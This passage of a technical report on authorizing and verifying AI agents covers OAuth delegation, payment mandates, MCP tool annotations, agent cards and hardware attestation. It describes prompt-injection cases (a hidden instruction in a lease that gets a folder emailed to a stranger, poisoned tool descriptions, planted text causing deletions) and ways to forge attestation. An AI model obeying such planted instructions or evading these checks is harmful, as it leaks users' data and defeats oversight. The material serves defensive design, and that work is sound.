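| T3 | Mailing agent | The employee | Mail service | `mail.send` |

The translation agent cannot use T1 at the mail service, because T1 has the wrong audience. T2 no longer covers translation. The authorization server's policy determines how far the scope shrinks at each exchange. T3 can also include a nested list of the agents that acted earlier, but RFC 8693 requires services to consider only the current agent in access decisions and treat the earlier ones as informational.

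The mail service receives only T3. It can verify that the authorization server signed T3, that the server named this employee as the subject, and that the mailing agent is the caller entitled to present it. It can't verify any of the following for itself:

- that the employee approved anything, since it relies on the authorization server having checked T1 and T2;
- that she knew a translation agent and a mailing agent would be involved;
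- that her approval concerned this lease;
- that the attachment is a faithful translation.

Adding a hash of the lease to T1 wouldn't solve the last problem, because the translation has a different hash and did not exist when the employee approved.

If the translation agent belongs to another company with its own authorization server, the chain also depends on one server accepting a statement signed by another. The agent exchanges its token for the signed statement, then presents it to the other company's server, which issues a new token. The mail service then relies on the second server, which relied on the first, for evidence of the employee's approval.

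Transaction tokens narrow permission inside a single service. The mail service may consist of several programs that receive requests, scan attachments and deliver emails. If they all pass the access token around, a thief who finds it in a log file can use it to send a new email. The service can instead exchange the access token on arrival for a short-lived token that contains the details of the request. According to Kasselman and colleagues, nobody can use that token for another transaction, or for the same one with altered details.

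The transaction token protects the request after it reaches the mail service. If the agent asked for the wrong recipient, the token preserves that error.

### A valid token and a stranger's address

Suppose the employee approves `mail.send` at 10:00 and the agent follows the hidden instruction in the lease at 10:05. The mail service finds a valid signature, the right audience, an expiry time that has not passed and a sufficient scope, so it sends the whole folder to the stranger.

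Security engineers call the agent in this position a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The landlord's side could not have obtained a token for the employee's mailbox, but it did not need one because the agent already had access.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) uses the same term for a different fault. When a server sits between agents and another company's service, an attacker can use stolen codes to get tokens that no user agreed to. The remedy is to ask for the user's consent for each newly registered client. This has no effect on the poisoned lease, because the document agent is a properly registered client and the employee did consent.

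The July changes do not help here either, because they concern whether the right program obtained the right token from the right server, and in this case it did. One change puts the tool's name in a header of the web request, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the body, which makes it easier to overlook the recipient. A rule that allows `send_message` allows messages to the stranger as well as to counsel. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also provides for copying chosen arguments into headers, and a gateway that received the recipient that way could distinguish between the two.

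To stop the email, the permission has to include the arguments that set its effect. Let the grant contain a recipient r and a hash h of the permitted attachment. The mail service then requires

recipient requested = r

H(attachment received) = h

in addition to the earlier checks. The designs compare as follows:

| Permission | Folder to a stranger | Wrong document to counsel | Approvals needed |
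|---|---|---|---|
| Scope `mail.send` | Allowed | Allowed | One |
| `mail.send` with a transaction token made on arrival | Allowed | Allowed | One |
| Grant naming counsel's address | Blocked | Allowed | One for each recipient |
| Grant naming counsel's address and the lease's hash | Blocked | Blocked | One for each document or new version |

OAuth can carry grants like these. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client request structured details as well as a scope, provided that the client, the authorization server and the mail service share a definition of the fields. Plain scopes can express such grants only in part. MCP lets a server determine which scopes a call needs based on its arguments, so the mail service could require an extra scope for any address outside an approved list. But once the employee had granted that scope, the token would cover every outside address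 until it expired.

Even the narrowest grant may not protect the employee if the agent requests it after reading the lease, because the hidden instruction can influence the request. For example, the agent might request approval for an address that differs from counsel's by one letter, and the mail service would then enforce that address exactly. A person also cannot tell from a hash what a file contains, so the approval screen has to show the file itself, and the software behind the screen has to show the same file that it hashes.

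### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to purchases. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop the payment side.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* starts from the assumption that a shopping agent is itself a potential attacker, because a language model handles its communication. The protocol therefore places the approval and the checks in ordinary code. Suppose counsel needs a certified copy of the property's title and an agent buys one for $40 while the employee is at her desk:

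1. The seller signs a checkout, which lists the item and the price.
2. The agent prepares two mandates that contain a hash of the checkout. The Checkout Mandate is for the seller and the Payment Mandate is for the companies that handle the money.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen run by code with no language model in it, shows the purchase to the employee. She approves, and the mandates are signed.
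4. The agent presents the Payment Mandate to the holder of the employee's payment details, which checks it and releases a payment credential.
5. The agent presents the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the seller, which hashes the checkout and compares the result with the hash in the mandate.

If something makes the agent order ten copies after the approval, the seller's new checkout has a different hash, so the old mandate does not match it. The seller also can't raise the price unnoticed. In the version for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the mandate must contain the whole checkout and the seller's signature, so the signature on the mandate also covers the seller's signature.

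If the employee will be away at checkout, she approves an "open" mandate that sets conditions, such as one certified copy for at most $50. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the matching private key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular checkout, and the seller and the payment companies check the conditions that apply to them.

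A verifier can check that a purchase meets the conditions, although AP2's designers describe this as checking that it matches the user's intent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but a verifier can check closeness to the stage only if somebody has defined it, since each type of condition needs a data format and an algorithm for evaluating it. The agent drafts the conditions from its reading of the request and must repeat its understanding back to the user before she approves them. If she misses an error at that point, every later check will enforce it.

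The protocol has other weaknesses. A verifier may accept an approved agent provider's signature in place of the user's, and then the evidence that she approved is the provider's word. The shopping agent must not use one open mandate for several checkouts, but AP2 treats that agent as a possible attacker. A seller who sees only one of the checkouts could not detect a breach, although the company that releases the payment credentials might. Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

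Still, a mandate is far stronger evidence than a scope. In a dispute over a purchase, the seller can produce the item, the price and an approval that covers both. In a dispute over an email sent under `mail.send`, the mail service can show only that the employee let the agent send mail. Mandates suit purchases because the seller has to state the item and the price before anyone pays. Email has no equivalent step, so the firm would have to add one by fixing the recipient and the attachment and showing them to the employee before the agent sends the email.

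### The price in approvals

An employee whose agent sends forty emails a day would then face forty approval screens, enough to encourage the approval without reading that NIST described. After thirty-nine correct emails, the employee has little reason to check the fortieth, which may have the altered address. The mail service would then hold a valid signed, argument-bound grant for an email that nobody had checked.

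Broad permission has the opposite weakness. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) points out that a person consents once under OAuth, but the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the person never pictured. Step-up authorization asks the person to approve again, but only when the agent needs a new kind of access. The agent already has `mail.send`, so it can send the folder to a stranger without further approval.

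A firm can combine the two. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, distinguishes a standing grant, which covers a class of future actions, from authorization for a single action. The document agent could have a standing grant to email counsel's address and need fresh approval for any other. Most of the forty emails would then go out without a prompt, and prompts for unfamiliar addresses would be rare enough to attract attention. For a job this narrow, that looks like the better choice, although the agent could still send counsel the wrong document.

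### The case for authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument for grants of this kind. It argues that services need to know whom an agent acts for and within what limits, and that existing login standards can carry this information. The proposed design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing users in, with separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. A service that checks all three can trace a request to a person who is responsible for it. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in everyday language into access rules that people can inspect.

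The argument holds for accountability. An employee who delegated nothing can show that no token names her, and two companies that disagree about an email can at least establish who granted which permissions.

Translating everyday language into rules is the harder part. "Send counsel whatever she needs for the lease" has to become a list of addresses, files and dates. AIMS calls an agent's task its "mission" and leaves the step from mission to permissions out of scope. If a language model does the translating, it can misread the employee. If the employee checks the resulting rules, she has to foresee which documents they will let through from a folder that other people keep adding to.

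A grant does not record what the user thought she was agreeing to. One employee may think "send mail on your behalf" means sending a particular lease to a particular lawyer, while another thinks it means sending anything to anyone. Both click the same button, and the authorization server issues them tokens that differ only in the user's name. Dissanayaka writes that even when a grant is valid, OAuth "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it".

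The same is true of a grant that names the recipient and the exact file. Suppose the employee approves sending the lease to counsel, and ten minutes later a message arrives in the folder saying that counsel has left the case and now represents the landlord. The grant is still valid and the address and hash still match, so the mail service will deliver the lease.

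## Capability declarations: what agents and tools say about themselves

A grant for `mail.send` is useful only if the firm knows what the mail service's tool does when the agent calls it. The firm usually learns this from the service's own description of the tool. Similarly, another company's agent reads a card that the firm wrote to decide whether to send work to the document agent. Both the description and the card are capability declarations, machine-readable statements of what a tool or agent can do or how it behaves. Anyone who relies on one has to judge a claim that a provider makes about its own tool or agent.

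### Four hints about a tool

Besides a tool's name, description and argument schema, the definition that an MCP server supplies can include optional annotations, according to Model Context Protocol. The annotations are mainly for the harness, and since March 2025 they have included four true-or-false hints about behaviour:

| Hint | Question | Value to assume if missing | What a client can do if the hint is true | A fair value for `send_message` |
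|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False | Skip the confirmation | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it delete or overwrite things, as well as add them? | True | Warn the user first | Arguably false |
| `idempotentHint` | Does repeating the same call have no further effect? | False | Retry after a failure | False, since counsel would get two copies |
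| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with an open-ended set of outside parties? | True | Treat its output as possibly hostile | True |

Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* explains that the destructive and idempotent hints matter mostly for tools that can change something. The default values are deliberately pessimistic, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data and interact with external entities.

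Even values declared honestly can mislead. Sending an email erases nothing, so the mail service can defend `destructiveHint: false`, although nobody can take the email back. A harness that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would send the whole folder to a stranger without asking. The publisher of the folder-reading tool could fairly mark it as read-only and closed to the outside world, even though the lease in the folder came from outside, from the landlord's side.

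The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it lets each client decide which servers to trust. According to Model Context Protocol, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint. In practice, most clients trust a server because the user chose to install it.

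The rule matters most for hints that a tool is safe. A client loses little by showing a warning when an unknown server marks a tool as destructive. But if the server wrongly marks a tool as read-only and the client skips the warning, the user has no chance to stop a deletion.

### What publishers declare and what clients do with it

In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected tool definitions from every remote server they could reach in the official MCP registry (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). They obtained definitions for 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers, without calling any of them. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the collection and filled in all four hints every time. Without that publisher, the share fell to 52.8%.

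Many of the values were also uninformative, because servers often set the destructive hint on tools already marked as read-only. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were marked as potentially destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of 195 servers. Each server with tools annotated either all of them or none.

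Clients make even less use of the hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 popular open-source hosts, which are applications and developer kits that run agents. They used an AI coding agent to trace what each host's code does by default before an ordinary tool call. A second agent from another vendor repeated the work for 20 hosts and agreed every time. Thirty-two hosts had no approval step, seven asked the user before ordinary calls, and one left the decision to a language model. Only Codex CLI, a coding agent, based its decision on annotations. Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing on 39 of the 41 hosts.

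Yao and colleagues then paired the hosts with a sample of destructive tools from the registry. For the 25 hosts that were applications, 60.7% of pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application asked the user unless a tool's publisher had marked it as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But users would see many more prompts. Among tools that looked risky but turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

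The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with hints that suggest they are safe. Some publishers may have set those hints in good faith, because Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive and a publisher following MCP's definition might not. Codex CLI's rule would handle `send_message` better, since it also asks for approval of non-destructive tools that reach outside parties.

### Proposals for more annotations

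By early 2026, developers had submitted five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The most prominent, written jointly by people at GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. Another covers governance and user interfaces, and the other three propose hints named `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. An interest group is reviewing the proposals and now counts six, but under Model Context Protocol's rules it can only make recommendations. The group is also considering whether to attach annotations to a tool's responses as well as to its definition. The folder tool could then mark the landlord's lease as outside material without marking every file that way.

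Much of the interest comes from what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can pass private data to whoever wrote the untrusted content. The document agent has all three, since it reads the firm's files, opens the landlord's lease and sends email. No single tool's annotations reveal the combination, but a harness with labels for all three could detect it. After the agent opened the lease, the harness could require approval for every email in that session.

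The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say that annotations can trigger confirmation prompts, help users understand a tool and serve as one input to a policy engine, but cannot make a model resist prompt injection or stop a server's operator from lying. A firm that needs a guarantee against leaks should use network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. The maintainers therefore ask whether each proposal is a hint or a contract, and assign contracts to the parts of the system that can enforce them.

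### The agent card and its signature

An A2A agent card describes a whole agent. The document agent's card might contain these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Document Agent | Identifies the agent to people and programs |
| Skill identifier | `send_to_counsel` | Gives other agents a fixed label for the skill |
| Skill description | "Emails documents from the lease folder to outside counsel" | Helps other agents decide whether to send it a task |
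| Tags and examples | "lease", "Send counsel the latest draft" | Help with matching |
| Security schemes | OAuth, with the authorization server's address | Show callers how to authenticate |
| Signature | A key identifier and the signature value | Lets callers detect changes to the card |

A caller can partly test the security schemes by trying to connect with and without a token. The skill descriptions are harder to check because they are written in ordinary sentences. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that designers made these declarations for finding agents and routing work to them, not for enforcing limits.

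Signing is optional. When a card has a signature, a client checks it in four steps:

1. It reads the signature's header, which identifies the key and the algorithm.
2. It obtains the public key from a store it trusts or from an address in the header, which it also needs a reason to trust.
3. It removes the signature field and puts the remaining fields into a canonical form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
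4. It verifies the signature over those bytes and the header.

Now suppose the firm is choosing between two translation agents. Both companies sign cards with the sentence "Translates legal documents and deletes them afterwards". One company deletes the documents and the other keeps every file. If c₁ and c₂ are the two signed texts, the firm computes

Verify(first company's key, H(c₁), s₁) = true

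Verify(second company's key, H(c₂), s₂) = true

The false card passes because the calculation uses only the text, the signature and the key, not the contents of either company's disks.

The signature still has some value because the firm can produce the card in a dispute, just as it could produce a signed request. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposed format for claims that auditors can recheck later, classes an agent's statement about its own capability as weak grounding and a third party's test as strong grounding.

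### Restricting, inspecting and testing

One tool in a study of MCP servers claimed to execute database queries "safely". Its code ran any command it received and saved the changes. If the firm wanted to use such a tool to look up leases in a database, it could protect itself in three ways:

| Method | What the firm does | What it establishes | How long that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Gives the tool a database account that can only read | The tool cannot change the database through that account | Until somebody changes the account's permissions |
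| Inspection | Reads the tool's code and finds the line that saves changes | What that version of the code can do | Until the code or a library it uses changes |
| Testing | Sends a command to delete a record in a copy of the database | How the tool handled that command | Strictly, only for that run |

Restricting the tool's access gives the firm the strongest guarantee because the database rejects the deletion. The record survives even if the tool's description is false, its code is careless or the model requests the wrong action. But the guarantee covers only what the firm restricted. A tool with a read-only account can still copy every lease it can read and send the copies elsewhere, or use another account if it has one.

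Reading the code can reveal behaviour that nobody would think to test, such as an upload that happens only on Sundays. If another company runs the tool, the firm also needs evidence that the server is running the same code. Inspection works less well for agents, because the harness's code shows which tools the document agent can call, but the model determines which one it calls after opening a particular lease.

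A failed test is strong evidence that a declaration is false, but a passed test is weaker evidence that it is true. How much a pass implies about untested inputs is a statistical question. Testing has the practical advantage of needing no access to the code.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

The database tool comes from *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of those tools, 17,030 had a usable description, and 1,907 of the descriptions (11.2%) disagreed with the code. Such mismatched tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

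Their detector collects the function behind each tool and the project code that the function calls, up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model whether the description matches the code and, separately, whether the two conflict. If the answers contradict each other, it uses a further prompt to decide. On 400 tools that the researchers also labelled by hand, asking only about a match found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only about a conflict found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch.

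The full method raised 8 false alarms and missed 5 mismatches in that set, which Shi and colleagues report as 96% precision and 97.5% recall. The recall figure is probably too high, because half the set came from tools the detector had flagged, and it flagged only 11% of tools overall. Five misses among 200 unflagged tools would imply about 380 among the 15,123 unflagged tools in the full collection. On that estimate, the detector found about 83% of mismatches, and the true mismatch rate is closer to 13%.

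Most mismatches were not dangerous. The most common kind, at 35.4% of mismatches, was a description that promised features the code did not have, which wastes an agent's time. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 2.8% of all the tools with descriptions. One converter for "local" PDF files uploaded them to an outside service. If the firm's agent used that converter on the lease, it would disclose the document to that service before anyone sent an email.

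Only 8.3% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the mismatches, so a firm could avoid much of the problem by dropping servers with several bad descriptions. Security scanners would help less, because they look for other faults. Agent Scan, which is built for agents and MCP servers, flagged 50 of the 197 confirmed mismatches, and the general code scanner Semgrep flagged 5. A clean result from these tools is therefore poor evidence that a description is accurate.

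### Poisoned descriptions and changed definitions

A tool's description can do harm even if the model never calls the tool, because the harness puts the description in the model's prompt. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides an instruction in the description. *MCPGuard* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to forward all user messages to the attacker's server. It also describes false "global rules", which tell the model to run the attacker's tool before any other. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that attackers can conceal such text with invisible characters, or put it in the descriptions of individual arguments, where a reviewer may not look.

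A poisoned tool description works like the hidden line in the lease, but it can reach the document agent's model earlier and may be present for every task. The landlord's text reaches the model only when the agent opens that file. A signature gives no protection if the attacker publishes the tool, because the attacker can sign the poisoned text.

Yao and colleagues measured a closely related attack, with the planted text in a tool's output. A user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one, and the list ended with an instruction to delete another. Four low-cost models deleted the extra note in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 to 215 of each model's 240 runs. A fifth model never did. The choice of model clearly matters, but these figures may not hold for more expensive models or for poisoned descriptions, which models read in a different place.

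Some of the tools in this experiment required the argument `confirm=true` before deleting anything. This requirement helped little because the models often supplied the argument themselves, even when the planted text did not mention it.

A publisher can also get a tool approved with an accurate definition and change the definition later, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for stronger tool definitions, gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts searching a user's documents for financial terms and uploading what it finds. Clients typically stored the user's approval and did not check the tool's full definition again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, reports that current clients still do not alert users when a definition changes.

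MCP has a notification for changes to a server's tool list, but the server sends it, so a dishonest operator can leave it out. The harness can do better by storing a hash of the definition d that the employee approved and requiring

H(d now) = H(d approved)

before each session. If the mail service rewrites its description, the hashes differ and the harness can ask for approval again. If the service changes only its code, perhaps to copy every attachment to another company, the definition and its hash stay the same.

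### Testing an agent against its card

AgentTrust, which Red Hat released as open-source software and described in August 2026, tests whether agents keep to their cards. It reads the skills on a card and generates three kinds of test message. For the document agent, they might be:

| Kind of message | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Send counsel the latest lease" | Do the task with the usual tools |
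| Out of scope | "Book a meeting room for tomorrow" | Refuse |
| Near miss | "Send the lease to the landlord's lawyer" | Refuse, although the task sounds familiar |

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance. If the tester has a trace, a record of the tools that the agent called, AgentTrust also builds a baseline of tools from the in-scope messages. The language model judges whether each tool in the baseline fits a declared skill. An agent that uses a declared tool for an out-of-scope request loses half its score for that reply. One call to an undeclared tool reduces its score for the whole test to zero.

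The traces reveal failures that don't show in the replies. Red Hat describes an agent that politely refuses an out-of-scope request after calling undeclared tools. In the opposite case, a weather agent answers a question about Tokyo from the model's general knowledge without looking up the weather. A tester who sees only the replies could rate both agents well. Red Hat finds that violations cluster around requests that fall just outside the agent's real job but share its vocabulary. The post gives no failure rate, so it is better evidence of what to look for than of how often agents fail.

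Red Hat acknowledges that the scoring model may share the agent's blind spots and that an adversarial agent could tailor its replies to score well. Shi and colleagues found that changing the question raised the detection rate from 47% to 100%, which suggests that this is a serious concern. The tests also cover only single exchanges. They may miss legitimate tools that an agent rarely uses, which makes the baseline unreliable for agents with dozens of tools.

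For the document agent, the biggest omission in AgentTrust's tests is the lease. AgentTrust sends its tests as user messages, so an agent could refuse every improper request from a user and still obey an instruction hidden in a file. The firm would have to add documents containing such instructions to the test folder, and repeat the tests after changing the model, instructions or tools. Red Hat plans to move from auditing violations afterwards to blocking them as they happen, which would require a different kind of control.

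### A credential that lapses when the tools change

Under AIMS, the document agent can acquire a new tool and keep its name and credential. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposed in March 2026 that such a change should make the credential unusable. The certificate would include a hash of the agent's tool list:

H(certified) = SHA-256(identifier, version, hash and permissions of every tool, in a fixed order)

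When the agent asks for access, the verifier computes the same hash from the agent's current list and requires

H(now) = H(certified).

The verifier also checks the chain of signatures behind the certificate, the agent's trust level and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. If the firm certified the agent with `read_folder` and `send_message` and somebody then adds a web browser, the hashes differ, and the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools.

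Zhou tested the system on five cooperating agents running on real language models. In 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, it raised no false alarms. It detected all seven attacks, while ordinary OAuth detected none. The checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. These results show that the mechanism works as designed and adds little delay. They are weaker evidence of its resistance to a determined attacker, since Zhou chose the attacks and only two of them involved a new or altered tool. The others included swapping the model and tampering with the log.

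The protection also depends on what goes into each tool's hash. For an open-source tool, Zhou hashes the source code, so changing a line invalidates the certificate. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description (name, version and schema). The mail service is closed-source, so its operator could start copying attachments without invalidating the agent's certificate.

The verifier also needs an accurate tool list. A compromised harness could submit the certified list while using a browser that is not on it, unless something outside the harness observes the calls. In one demonstration, Zhou put a proxy between the agent and its tools, which makes an unlisted tool harder to hide if every call has to pass through the proxy. Sharing the list also shows outsiders which tools a firm uses. A more elaborate version lets the agent prove that it has a valid certificate without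 disclosing the whole list, but takes about 14 milliseconds to verify instead of 0.1.

Zhou leaves conversations and documents out of the hash because every new message would otherwise invalidate the certificate. The poisoned lease therefore does not change anything the verifier compares, and Zhou's system can only help investigators trace the injection afterwards.

Frequent updates would again lead the firm to approve changes without reading them. If the agent used fifty open-source tools and each changed monthly, the firm would have about fifty changes a month to approve. The document agent needs only two tools, so its list should change far less often.

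## Attesting the software, hardware and model

Zhou's certificate relies on the harness to report its own tools. In remote attestation, the processor instead measures the software at startup and signs the result with a key that the software cannot read. An issuer can ask for this evidence before giving the document agent a credential, and the mail service can ask for it before accepting a request. For the lease email, the evidence bears on provenance, the claim that a particular harness and model produced the message.

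### How a machine reports what it loaded

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, an IETF document about how one system can judge the state of another. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide the work among three roles:

- The attester is the machine that runs the document agent. It produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier compares the evidence with the values it expects. The processor's maker, a cloud company or an auditor could run this service.
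- The relying party is the mail service, which reads the verifier's result and decides what to do with the agent's request.

The mail service can also do the verifier's job itself, as it did for signatures and access tokens. Either way, the manufacturer has to vouch for the hardware, usually with a certificate for its signing key, and somebody has to supply reference values, the hashes that approved software should produce.

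A typical exchange runs like this:

1. The machine starts. Each layer of software hashes the next one before running it, so the firmware measures the operating system, which measures the harness. Call the combined result m.
2. The harness creates a key pair in protected memory. Call the public key k.
3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce n.
4. The hardware puts the three values together as e = (m, n, k) and computes s = Sign(hardware's private key, H(e)).
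5. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate for the hardware's key, and then requires

Verify(hardware's public key, H(e), s) = true

n in the evidence = n sent

m ∈ reference values

If an employee had removed the approval screen from the harness, m would differ and the third test would fail. When the agent later signs its request to the mail service with the private key matching k, the service can use the evidence to link the request to the machine the verifier checked.

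The hardware usually isolates the measured software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects only selected parts of a program. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX, which can run existing software without extensive changes.

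Graphics processors, which do most of a model's arithmetic, now have a similar facility. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks a signed report from the graphics processor together with measurements from an Intel or AMD TEE. The protected machine receives the key that decrypts the model only after these checks pass. NVIDIA reports inference at up to 98% of the unprotected speed, which is a vendor's best case but suggests that speed is no longer much of an objection.

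The nonce n proves that the hardware signed the evidence after the verifier sent n, but the measurement inside may date from startup. Birkholz and colleagues add that the machine's state can change immediately after the signature. NVIDIA says its own check typically happens only once, at startup. If the document agent started at 9:00 and sends the lease at 10:05, a verifier that asks again at 10:05 gets a new signature over a description of the machine as it was at 9:00.

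### What a verifier can measure in an agent

An agent has more parts than the program that the processor loads. Some of them stay fixed for the length of a job and others change with every step:

| Part of the document agent | Can the firm hash it before the run? | Who can supply a reference value? | Does it change during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Yes | Its publisher, or anyone who can rebuild it from source | No, unless it loads new code |
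| Standing instructions | Yes | The firm | Not normally |
| Tool list | Yes | The firm | Only if the harness allows new tools |
| Open model weights | Yes | The model's publisher | No |
| Closed model at a provider | No | The provider | The firm cannot tell |
| Employee's request | No | Nobody | It arrives during the run |
| Context, including the lease | No | Nobody | At every step |
| Memory from earlier jobs | Yes, but only its state at the start | Nobody outside the firm | Whenever the agent saves something |
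| Results from tools | No | Nobody | At every call |

The hardware measures only what it loads, so the firm has to arrange for the instructions and the tool list to enter the evidence. One way is to let the harness hash each file before using it and add the result to a running value r in the protected hardware:

r(new) = H(r(old), H(file))

The software can extend r but cannot set it back, so a harness cannot erase the record of a file once it has made one. The verifier still has to trust the harness to record every file, which is why measuring the harness comes first.

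A matching hash is informative only if somebody knows what the hashed file does. If the harness is open source and independent people can rebuild it to the same bytes, the mail service can learn a good deal from a match. The firm's standing instructions are probably private. If the firm shares only their hash, the mail service can detect that the instructions have changed since last week but cannot read either version.

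Open model weights are easier to identify because their publisher can post the hash. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is slow to hash as one file. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individually submitted Internet-Draft that expires on 2 October 2026, proposes hashing each layer of such models separately and combining the results in a tree, so that one hash at the top covers them all. Such a hash would be firmer evidence than a model card, the publisher's description of a model. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model matches it.

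A hash can't measure how much two models differ, though. Companies often quantize models, storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory, and the smaller copy has an entirely different hash from the original. So does a copy with a planted back door. Sharif proposes that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of how much each layer's weights changed, and suggests rejecting copies with abnormally large errors. That would catch crude tampering, but Sharif also cites research in which attackers planted harmful behaviour in quantized models with an 88.7% success rate, and those models passed standard security checks.

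The items in the lower half of the table are harder to attest. The harness could hash every prompt and add the hash to r, and the evidence would then cover the lease. But the verifier's third test needs a reference value, and nobody could have computed one for a prompt that did not exist until 10:05. The verifier would therefore have nothing to compare the hash with at the time of the email, though an investigator could use it later to confirm which text the model received.

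### Attacks on the memory

Attestation depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret and its measurements intact. Researchers broke both in 2025 and 2026 with cheap interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a server's processor and its memory modules.

The memory modules are separate chips, so a TEE encrypts whatever it writes to them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks to the encryption used in current server TEEs, which always produces the same ciphertext from the same data at the same address under the same key. An eavesdropper can't read the data directly but can recognise a value that has appeared before. Older SGX hardware for personal computers varied the encryption on every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), manufacturers gave up that protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

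| Attack | Made public | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Extracts secrets |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Forges SGX evidence |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Forges SGX and TDX evidence |
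| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Gives an attacker's virtual machine an approved measurement |

The WireTap attack extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that a more advanced device might work on DDR5, the memory in newer servers, because nobody had fixed the underlying weakness. Two other attacks, TEE.fail and DDRop, did work on DDR5, each using a different method.

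TEE.fail recovers a secret key while the processor is using it to make a signature. The processor repeatedly looks up entries in a table, and the key determines which ones. The attacker records the ciphertext of every entry as the processor fills the table. Each lookup during the signature then produces a ciphertext the attacker has already seen, so the sequence of lookups reveals the key. Chuang and colleagues used this method to take an Intel key from a machine whose official status was fully up to date. With that key they could sign evidence for any software on any computer, without using a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a front end for a language model without TEE protection, by presenting evidence from another computer as their own.

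If the firm, or someone in its server room, did this with the document agent, they could remove the harness's approval screen and run the harness on an ordinary server. The mail service would still receive a valid signature, its own nonce and the hash of the approved harness, so all three tests would pass.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no stolen key and exploits the fact that server TEEs do not check whether data in memory is current. An interposer causes an error on the line that carries commands to the memory module and suppresses the alert, so the module discards the write and the processor carries on. The old data still decrypts normally. By dropping the writes that should clear a new table of memory addresses, the attacker can leave false entries in it and gain access to memory that only Intel's trusted firmware should control.

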